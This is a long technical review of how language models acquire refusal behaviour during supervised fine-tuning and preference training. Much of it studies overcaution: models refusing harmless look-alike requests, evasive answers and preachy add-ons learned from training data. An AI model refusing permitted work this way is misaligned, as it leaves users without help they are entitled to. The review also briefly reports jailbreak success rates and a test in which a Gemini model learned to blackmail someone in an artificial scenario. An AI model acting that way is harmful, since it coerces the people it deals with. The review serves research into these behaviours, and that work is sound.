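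Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of these datasets by training the 8-billion-parameter model again without them. Its average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its overall average across twelve scores fell from 60.1 to 58.0, but the safety score is one of the twelve and accounts for about three-quarters of the drop. The average of the other eleven fell only from 57.1 to 56.5.

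Some individual scores moved more than that. A reading test and a test of exact instruction following each fell by almost two points, while both math scores rose slightly. Lambert and colleagues concluded that safety data is mostly independent of the rest of the mixture, so it changes safety without much effect on other skills. They also found that contrasting harmless prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent over-refusal.

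The 74.7 that remained was nearly as high as the 75.2 that Meta's own chat version of the same Llama 3.1 base model scored on these tests, even though Meta trained its version for safety. The base model alone cannot explain the 74.7, because two other SFT models that outside groups built on Llama 3 bases scored only 43.5 and 47.8. Something in the rest of the Tülu 3 mixture, or something missing from the other two models' mixtures, probably made the difference.

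Leftover refusals are an obvious possible explanation, especially those in the mixture's real GPT-4 conversations, which come from the WildChat collection. The published ablations can't confirm this because they remove one group of datasets at a time, never both WildChat and the safety datasets. Removing only WildChat raised the safety score slightly, from 93.1 to 95.2, so its conversations did not improve the score when the safety datasets were present. They could still matter when those datasets are absent.

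### Refusals inherited from other chatbots

SFT developers often use a stronger model, called the teacher, to write responses for the model they are training. If the teacher declines a prompt, its refusal becomes a training example unless developers filter it out. Vicuna was fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Bianchi and colleagues observed that Vicuna refused to explain how to kill someone, and attributed such behavior to safeguards it had learned from ChatGPT.

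People can also put refusals into a general dataset. Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, a model trained on conversations that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project. It gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for the Alpaca-trained LLaMA. The researchers inferred that the volunteers' data contained some safety examples.

Some of the gap between Guanaco and the Alpaca-trained models may also come from the prompt. Guanaco's prompt opened with almost the same description of a helpful, polite assistant that had made the base model Pythia refuse far more often, while the Alpaca-trained models had no such description.

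*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) examines the refusals in several public datasets. The researchers started with a few known refusals, searched for responses with similar meanings, and had a language model check the matches. Human annotators then sorted 8,650 examples into categories. Some categories cover requests that the model should not fulfill, for example because they are illegal or invade someone's privacy, and the rest cover requests that it cannot fulfill, for example because it lacks the information or cannot produce images.

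LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, supplied the most refusals, at 4,894. OpenOrca, which contains responses from OpenAI models, supplied 1,315, and a ShareGPT collection supplied 884. Alpaca supplied 120, and Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote by hand, supplied 27. These counts are roughly consistent with most refusals coming from chatbots, but chatbots are not the only source, since 1,182 refusals came from Natural Instructions, a collection of conventional language tasks.

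These counts are not refusal rates, because the search kept only the closest matches and the datasets differ greatly in size. The categories are also uncertain. When four people labeled the same 501 examples, all four agreed on a single category for only 27 percent. Even so, the audit found many refusals unrelated to harm, so a model can learn to apologize and decline from a dataset with no harmful prompts.

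The best available figure for the refusal rate comes from Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026). The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a second response to each. At least one of the two responses was a refusal for 210 prompts, or 2.1 percent. WildGuardMix supplied 89 of those prompts, and the others may come from other safety datasets, so the figure is an upper limit on unplanned refusals in the sample.

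Public preference datasets are less reliable sources of refusals than their names suggest. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which developers use to train models to be helpful and harmless, contains many evasive responses. In one example, a user asks for the best time of day to rob a convenience store, and the assistant says it isn't familiar with stealing from convenience stores. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included HH-RLHF, often told users that it did not understand a harmful request. Its average harm score was 1.65, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA fine-tuned on data that included 500 safety examples.

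The WildJailbreak team used the preferred responses from HH-RLHF and a similar dataset as SFT examples, along with a set of responses to jailbreak prompts. This raised the attack success rate on HarmBench to 66.0 percent, from 59.1 percent when they trained on general data with refusals filtered out. They suspected that a preferred response is often not good enough to imitate, even though it is better than the alternative.

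### Neutral stances learned from WildChat

A teacher model's habits may also influence how a model answers political questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca. During training, they asked each model 550 questions that call for a value judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting the position, opposing it or staying neutral.

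Training on WildChat made the models more neutral. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, where 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat responses that the team sampled were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca responses were supportive.

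Bhatia and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the WildChat responses and tends to give neutral answers that resemble refusals. They did not test this by removing such answers and training again. WildChat's prompts also differ from Alpaca's because real users wrote them, so the comparison cannot isolate the teacher model's influence.

The experiment measured stances, not refusals. A neutral response might help the user by setting out the arguments for and against immigration, or it might decline to discuss the subject. The results show that a model can quickly learn a teacher's reluctance to take sides, but not that WildChat made the models decline more requests.

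### Training on data without refusals

The WildJailbreak team ran the closest test of SFT without any refusals by filtering refusals out of the SFT mixture for Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. That mixture had no dedicated safety dataset, but it included ShareGPT conversations and GPT-4 responses.

The team removed every example whose response contained a stock phrase such as "I apologize, but", because some responses to harmful prompts began with a refusal and then complied, which would teach the model to contradict itself. About 300,000 examples remained. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the original mixture and on the filtered one.

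| Test | Original mixture | Refusals filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests that obtained harmful output | 20.8% | 59.1% |
| Well-known jailbreak prompts that succeeded | 49.7% | 66.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 83.0% | 79.5% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 9.6% | 8.4% |

On HarmBench, filtering out refusals nearly tripled the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Refusals that nobody had deliberately added had therefore provided much of the protection expected from a safety dataset. Because the base model and training method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that refusals inherited through SFT affect behavior.

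But the filtered model still refused almost four-fifths of the unsafe XSTest prompts. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how the team counted refusals. On XSTest, GPT-4 labeled a response a refusal if it declined or only warned that the request was improper, so a response that warned the user and then helped could count as a refusal. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) calls such responses "deceptive compliance". The HarmBench classifier instead checked for harmful output. XSTest's unsafe prompts may also be easier to recognize as harmful.

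If many of the XSTest refusals were real, they may have come from indirectly worded refusals left in the data, since the filter searched only for stock phrases. Or they may have come from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which sometimes refuses without any chat training. The team did not run the base model on the same prompts, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A more thorough filter might not settle the question either. Google DeepMind studied two other unwanted behaviors that Gemini 3 Flash learned during SFT: doubting that the year was 2026, and blackmailing someone in an artificial test scenario. Removing the prompts most closely related to each behavior had almost no effect on it, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's responses with ones from the OLMo data largely eliminated it.

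A model can learn a teacher's habits from responses that do not obviously display them. Refusal may not spread this way, but if it does, a model that still refuses after refusals are filtered out of its training data may have learned to do so from the teacher's other responses rather than from pretraining. Replacing the refusals with helpful responses from a different teacher would be a better test than deleting them, at least for harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, it would mean training the model to give harmful help.

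Google DeepMind's companion post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), reports that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as RL. The finding covers only Gemini, and it does not show how much pretraining contributes without SFT.

SFT data with no refusals can also weaken a model's existing tendency to refuse. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed how training on each of the 939,343 Tülu 3 examples would change a model's weights, then removed the 20 percent whose changes were most similar to those produced by unsafe responses. Training on the remaining data reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22 percent.

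Most of the harmful influence was not visible in the text. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems, plain coding tasks and failed attempts to use software tools. Reddy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, selected by a similar method, raised the attack success rate to over 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random ones.

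If a model rarely refuses after SFT without refusal examples, the base model may still have had a tendency to refuse that the general examples suppressed. This may have happened when LLaMA 7B was fine-tuned on Alpaca. The number of refusal examples needed probably depends on both the base model and the rest of the data, so the 500 to 1,000 that worked for LLaMA are not a general rule.

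## How refusal spreads to benign requests during fine-tuning

Training on refusal examples also changes how a model responds to requests the examples do not cover. In the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* experiment, models refused more benign requests as the amount of safety data increased, even though the training labels were correct.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer base models (Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, and Llama 3 8B). They trained the models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. After training, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, and the smallest to about 75 percent. But all three also refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

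### Refusal probability during training

A model can become more likely to refuse a prompt well before it actually refuses. To detect this, Lu and colleagues added up the probabilities that the response would begin with each phrase on a fixed list of refusals. Some phrases overlap, such as "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request", so the sum is a rough index, not an exact probability.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and tracked its probability of refusing three prompts. The harmful prompt asked about "terminating people I don't like", a benign look-alike asked how to eliminate jobs at the user's company, and a normal prompt asked what happens when a hurricane forms. Refusal probability for the harmful prompt and the look-alike rose and fell together. Even for the hurricane prompt, it reached about 10 percent in the early and middle parts of training.

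Three prompts are weak evidence, but average refusal across several hundred prompts also rose sharply for all three types. In the two larger models, refusal of the hurricane prompt barely changed, so the spread to entirely ordinary requests may mostly affect small models.

The researchers' explanation is that prompts share weights. A training step that makes refusal more likely after one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for others. If the model trains on prompt $x$ with response $y$, the effect on another prompt $x'$ is approximately

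$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. $G$ describes how the loss on the training example depends on the scores the model gives to each possible next token. $K$ carries the resulting change over to $x'$, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The similarity term $K$ is the product of the two prompts' gradients:

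$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

where $z(x)$ are the next-token scores after $x$, and the gradient records how much each weight affects them. If the scores for both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, $K$ is large and a refusal learned on one prompt carries over to the other. If the gradients have nothing in common, $K$ is near zero and the second prompt hardly changes. The team applied the formula only to the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

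They then estimated $K$ for 25 prompts of each type. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes stayed high and changed little throughout training, so fine-tuning on refusals did not separate the two groups.

However, the researchers reported only the size of $K$, not its sign. A large value means that training on harmful prompts strongly affects look-alikes, but it doesn't tell us whether the training favors refusal. Finding out requires comparing a refusal with a helpful response to the same look-alike.

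### Why harmful examples favor refusal

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared loss gradients from harmful training examples with those from benign prompts that resembled harmful ones. Their main experiments used chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had already been through safety training. For each benign prompt, they computed the gradients for a helpful response and for a refusal. Gradients from the harmful examples were more similar to the refusal gradient than to the helpful-response gradient.

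The harmful examples' gradients also resembled one another, so their effects tend to add up during training. For 200 harmful prompts with refusals, ten directions accounted for 78 percent of the gradients' total squared size. For 200 harmless prompts, the figure was 29 percent with helpful responses and 57 percent when the team paired the prompts with the same refusals. So the repetitive refusal text explains much of the similarity, but the harmful prompts add to it.

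To measure a model's preference for refusing, Chen and colleagues define a refusal margin. For a look-alike $x$ with a refusal $y'$ and a helpful response $y$, it is

$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A positive margin means that the refusal is more likely than the helpful response. One small training step on harmful examples, with average gradient $\bar g$, changes the margin by about

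$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g' - g)\cdot \bar g = \eta\,(A + R)$$

where $g'$ and $g$ are the loss gradients for the refusal and the helpful response. In this formula, $A$ is the part of the product that lies in the main harmful directions, and $R$ is the remainder. If $A > |R|$, a small enough step always increases the margin. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the margin grows whenever $A + R$ is positive.

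As an example with invented numbers, suppose gradients have only two components, the first of which lies along the main harmful direction. Let $\bar g = (2, 0.5)$, $g' = (1.5, -0.2)$ and $g = (0.5, 1)$. Then $g' - g = (1, -1.2)$, so $A = 2$ and $R = -0.6$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the margin rises by 0.14. If it started at -0.10, it ends at 0.04, and the refusal goes from 0.90 to 1.04 times as likely as the helpful response, even though the model has not trained on the look-alike.

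If the model also trains on the look-alike with its helpful response, $g$ replaces $\bar g$ in that step, the product is -0.7, and the margin falls by 0.07. Two such steps would cancel one harmful step.

Chen and colleagues tested the condition on 200 look-alikes from outside the training data, after each of five passes through that data. It held for 70 to 84 percent of them, depending on the model and the pass. Predicted changes in the margin correlated only modestly (0.24 to 0.37) with the actual changes after one harmful step. The formula therefore describes a real effect but leaves much of the change unexplained, and the researchers do not present that effect as the only cause of over-refusal.

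A simple classifier trained on Llama 2 7B's activations best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes at layer 13 of 32, where it scored 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By layer 29, its score had fallen to 0.68. The middle of the model thus has information that could prevent many over-refusals, but less of it remains usable near the output.

### Harmless wording that predicts refusal

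The gradient measurements do not identify which features of a harmful prompt lead to refusals of benign requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points to the harmless wording that most harmful requests contain. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, includes the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse requests like this may learn to associate the phrases themselves with refusal. The paper calls such phrases refusal triggers.

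To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep those events without the harm. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then gave GPT-4o the new prompt and repeated the process if it did not answer helpfully. GPT-4o also wrote three further versions, each less similar to the original.

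The table shows how often a Llama 3 8B model refused these prompts. The team started with an "uncensored" version, which rarely refused anything.

| Prompt | Before safety training | After training on refusals alone | After training on refusals and ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrase of it | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Version that may drop one detail | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
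| Version that may drop any details | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When the training mix included ordinary examples, the model refused less often the less the prompts resembled the harmful originals, as the trigger explanation predicts. Without ordinary examples, the model refused nearly everything, so its refusals did not depend on any particular trigger.

The researchers also compared activations inside a Llama 2 chat model that they had trained only on refusals. For each prompt in Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, they computed the cosine similarity between its last-token activations and each trigger's activations, averaged over layer 15 and all later layers. They then averaged the similarities to the prompt's 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest triggers. Prompts that the model refused were closer to the triggers than prompts it answered.

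This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the distances were measured after safety training, when the model refused about 95 percent of the triggers. Two prompts could therefore have similar activations simply because the model was about to refuse both. A better test would measure the distances before safety training and check whether they predict later refusals.

### How the wording of refusals affects over-refusal

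*Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the training prompts fixed and changing only the responses. It divided each refusal into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. It then removed or moved the statement, or changed how specific the rationale was.

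The table shows the share of safe XSTest prompts with which each model complied.

| Safety responses in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
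| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Removing the statement increased compliance with harmless requests in every model, by 24 to 32 percentage points compared with the usual order of statement and rationale. Rationales that named the requested action worked even better. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at or below 8 percent on both main safety tests, although it was often slightly higher for models trained on rationales alone.

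These models still declined harmful requests. The Llama model trained on rationales alone said that blowing up a house was illegal and dangerous, but it gave instructions when asked how to blow up a balloon. The version trained with statements refused to answer either question directly.

The judge counted evasive responses as refusals. By its count, the Llama model trained only on rationales complied with 71 percent of the safe prompts, compared with 74 percent according to human judgment and 79 percent according to WildGuard.

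Response length does not explain the difference. When the researchers cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a refusal statement, over-refusal remained much lower than with statements alone. The pattern held with up to 2,048 safety examples.

A repeated opening seems to make refusal easier to trigger, even if the opening is a friendly phrase rather than an apology. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale cut the Llama model's compliance from 71 to 44 percent. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of the original ones raised its compliance from 39 to 55 percent.

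The researchers also tested whether single words could trigger refusals. They added refusal statements only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. Compliance on 50 harmless prompts containing the word fell from 88 to 72 percent for "shoot", but only from 82 to 76 percent, or three prompts, for "kill". Individual words can thus become triggers, but the size of the effect varies.

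Prompt similarity alone cannot explain these results, because the prompts were the same in every condition. The formula Lu and colleagues use is compatible with them, since its $G$ term depends on the training response. Chen and colleagues found that shared refusal text concentrates the gradients, which suggests one way the response could matter.

### What adding look-alikes does

The trigger and gradient explanations predict different results when the training data include many look-alikes, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful responses. If a model refuses because certain harmless wording appears only with refusals, look-alikes that use the same wording should remove most of the over-refusal. On the gradient explanation, over-refusal can persist even with many look-alikes, because harmful examples keep pushing similar prompts toward refusal. The result depends on whether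 the helpful examples push those prompts more strongly toward compliance.

Three teams tested models on OR-Bench, a large set of look-alikes written by a language model.

| Experiment | Model | Change in training | OR-Bench refusals before the change | OR-Bench refusals after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Added look-alikes from XSTest | 28% | 31% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Added look-alikes from XSTest | 66% | 47% |
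| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Added look-alikes from XSTest | 41% | 41% |
| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | Replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 look-alikes made from triggers | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, chat version | Further fine-tuning on 500 examples, including 100 look-alikes | 73.5% | 34.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 7B, chat version | Further fine-tuning on 500 examples, including 100 look-alikes | 37.8% | 41.9% |

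The mixed results for the first three models fit the gradient explanation better. Even on XSTest, the source of the added look-alikes, compliance rose only from 73 to 75 percent, from 66 to 74 percent and from 79 to 84 percent. But XSTest has 250 safe prompts and the training data had 1,000 harmful ones, so the look-alikes may have been too few.

Look-alikes made from triggers reduced refusals much more than a far larger set of ordinary examples did, which supports the trigger explanation. Similarity to the harmful prompts mattered, since refusals on Koala rose from 21 percent to 55 and 60 percent when Xue and colleagues trained on less similar versions. But the model trained on the closest look-alikes still refused 59 percent of OR-Bench prompts, up from 17 percent before safety training. It also gave harmful help on 8.0 percent of the prompts in one safety test, compared with 1.4 percent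 for the model trained with Alpaca.

The Alpaca version refused 96 percent of grade-school math problems. Shared wording is unlikely to explain this, because such problems have little in common with harmful requests. Refusal had probably become close to a default response.

In Chen and colleagues' Llama 2 7B experiment, fine-tuning lowered the average refusal margin on look-alikes from 0.215 to -0.093. Harmful examples still pushed most look-alikes toward refusal, but the helpful examples had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The harmless requests in WildJailbreak may have kept over-refusal low in the same way.

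Halving the weight of harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B's compliance on OR-Bench only slightly, from 66.0 to 68.6 percent, but the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench fell from 96 to 86 percent. Much of the remaining over-refusal may have come from the chat model's earlier training.

The best test of the similarity explanation is to reduce the similarity first and then run the same fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues did this by adding a short stage that pushed apart the activations of harmful prompts and look-alikes. Gradient similarity fell, and Llama 3 8B's compliance on OR-Bench rose from 59 to 85 percent, while its safety score fell from 93 to 91 percent. However, when Chen and colleagues tried the same method on three chat models, two did worse on XSTest than with ordinary fine-tuning on look-alikes. Separating the prompts may work better before a model has learned to refuse.

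*Refuse without Refusal* also tested base models without fine-tuning them, by putting a few sample conversations in their prompts, including two about safety. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 52 percent of safe XSTest prompts when the safety samples contained a refusal statement and a rationale, and with 81 percent when they contained only the rationale. The weights never changed, so gradients from harmful examples cannot account for the difference. The base model must already have tended to extend refusals from harmful requests to harmless ones, and the wording of the samples affected how strongly it did so.

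## Preference and reward training as a source of refusal

In SFT, a model learns to refuse by imitating refusals that someone else wrote. Preference and reward training can instead reinforce refusals the model generates itself, so a model could learn to refuse even if its SFT data contained no refusals. Anthropic's 2022 chat models are close to a test case because they learned to refuse almost entirely from human preferences.

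### How raters made early models evasive

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers collecting helpfulness data asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response. Workers collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response, so the less harmful one counted as preferred. The first round of data had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

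The team trained a reward model on these choices. Its scores $r$ predict how likely a worker is to prefer response $A$ to response $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

If an apology scores 2 points higher than a set of harmful instructions, the predicted chance that a worker prefers the apology is 88 percent. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure needs no prewritten refusals. If the model sometimes declines a harmful request and those refusals score well, training will make it decline more often.

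Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A response like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognize harmful requests to use it, which is easier to learn than giving useful help.

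The rating task probably made this worse. Workers continued each conversation with the more harmful response, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of handling a harmful request well. The model could learn what to avoid, but not how to explain the harm or talk the user out of the request. The team partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the RL stage.

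The best evidence that the preference data caused the refusals comes from models that Anthropic trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers could provoke these models into harmful responses much more easily than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison also did worse than chance at predicting workers' choices on the other.

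Anthropic's models had no ordinary SFT stage, but in these first experiments they had already been trained to behave as if their prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This step may have produced some refusals. Later in 2022, Anthropic repeated the training without it, starting from the pretrained model. The researchers suspected that the model trained on both kinds of comparison still became increasingly evasive.

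A model can therefore learn to refuse without refusal examples in SFT. The pretrained model may still have contributed, since RL can only reward refusals that a model already produces occasionally.

### Changing what the raters reward

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed an earlier model's evasiveness to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful prompts. The researchers wanted a model that still declined harmful requests but always explained its objections.

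"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The model answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, using written principles from a set of 16. In one example, the first answer recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the revised one called this an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on helpful responses to ordinary requests.

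In the next stage, an AI model replaced the human raters for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and the AI rater chose the less harmful one according to a randomly selected principle. The team combined these choices with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran RL as before.

The resulting model was virtually never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it more harmless than the models trained on human harmlessness ratings. But the team had also changed the workers' instructions, telling them to choose the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. The researchers point out that part of the new model's advantage came from this different standard of judgment.

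The new method added both SFT on revised answers and AI ratings, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the model less evasive. Too much RL made the models preachy, and they added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage this overreaction appeared to help.

Anthropic published comparisons from its early work as HH-RLHF, so the raters' preference for evasion probably also shaped models trained elsewhere, such as MPT-7B-Chat.

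### The amount of safety data in Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tested how the amount of safety data affects a chat model. The team fine-tuned six versions from the same pretrained weights, each for two passes through the data. All six used the same roughly 0.9 million helpfulness examples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of about 0.1 million safety examples.

Meta scored the responses with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose substantially and the worst responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

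Using a trained refusal classifier, the team found some over-refusal that the averages did not show. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of the ordinary helpfulness prompts. It refused a far larger share of the 210 borderline prompts, which sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. False refusals on both sets increased with the amount of safety data.

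This experiment followed the SFT recipe, although Meta describes it as part of preference training. Its results therefore agree with those of Bianchi and colleagues at a much larger scale, but show little about what preference training adds. The safety scores also came from Meta's own reward model, so they are not an independent measure of harm.

More direct evidence comes from comparing an early SFT version of Llama 2 with a later version trained with RL on human preferences. When asked to write an email scamming someone out of $10,000, the SFT version wrote it and the later version refused. Safety scores also improved across Meta's test set. But the two versions were several rounds of development apart, so preference training may not account for the whole improvement.

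For Llama 3, Meta added borderline prompts with helpful responses to its supervised fine-tuning data to reduce false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports that the 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter models to reach similar safety.

### Comparing SFT with preference optimization

*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, from September 2026, compares three ways of training the same models to refuse. The researchers used ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that reason about the request before answering, and a preference method called odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model. It adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss:

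$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. A model trained with ORPO imitates the chosen response and learns to make the rejected one less likely. Even a perfectly controlled comparison with SFT would therefore measure the effect of adding a rejected response rather than the effect of preference training alone.

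The harmful-compliance test used 420 prompts based on StrongREJECT, most of them disguised by a jailbreak, and 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. A trained judge classified each response as harmful or not. The over-refusal test used phrase matching on responses to the 250 safe XSTest prompts.

| Model | Training | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
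|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base) | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None ("base") | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
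| | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO appears to beat ordinary SFT, with fewer harmful responses and less over-refusal in every model. But the training data differed between methods, although the researchers describe it as the same for all three. Both SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so the researchers matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data and obtained 11,179 training items. They mention no Alpaca prompts when describing the ORPO data.

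The ORPO models were trained on almost three times as many safety examples and apparently no ordinary instructions. This could explain much of the drop in harmful responses, even if preference optimization itself had no special effect.

Lower over-refusal is harder to explain this way. Xue and colleagues found that a model trained only on refusals declined almost everything, so leaving out ordinary instructions should have made over-refusal worse. But the chosen BeaverTails responses may include safe answers as well as refusals, or may decline in words that are not on the phrase list. The difference between ORPO and SFT in Gemma is also small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

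The ORPO version of Llama may also have become less capable of giving harmful help. It answered 28.5 percent of 200 four-option knowledge questions correctly, compared with 35.5 percent for the SFT version and 25 percent for random guessing. A harm judge would count a useless response to a harmful request as safe.

The Qwen starting model's 17.2 percent over-refusal may come from earlier chat training, because the model seems to be Alibaba's released reasoning model rather than a true base model. The researchers could switch its thinking mode on and off, a feature normally added in post-training.

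The two SFT versions make a fairer comparison because they used the same prompts. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and almost eliminated it in Gemma. It also sharply reduced harmful responses on StrongREJECT in Llama and Gemma, but results on WildJailbreak changed much less. Training on rationales had also reduced over-refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*.

The SFT data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, in which Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama 2 7B. After SFT on general data, the model gave harmful responses to 69.8 percent of undisguised harmful requests. Adding reasoning to the general data lowered this only to 63.4 percent, and adding safety data without reasoning lowered it to 43.9 percent. Adding both lowered it to 14.1 percent. Reasoning helped mainly when the training data also included examples of reasoning about harm.

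Hu and colleagues then tested DPO as a way to improve models after SFT with reasoning. For their own version of DPO, they had the fine-tuned model write several responses to each prompt, used another model to score them for harm, and paired responses whose scores clearly differed. With standard DPO, the rate of harmful responses to undisguised requests fell to 6.6 percent. This suggests that preference training can add to the effect of good SFT data, although the study measured harmful responses here, not refusals.

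### DPO after SFT in Arabic

DPO does not always increase refusal, even when half of the preference pairs favor refusing. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models that can respond in Arabic with SFT and then DPO. They tested the models on 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. A trained judge decided whether each response was a refusal.

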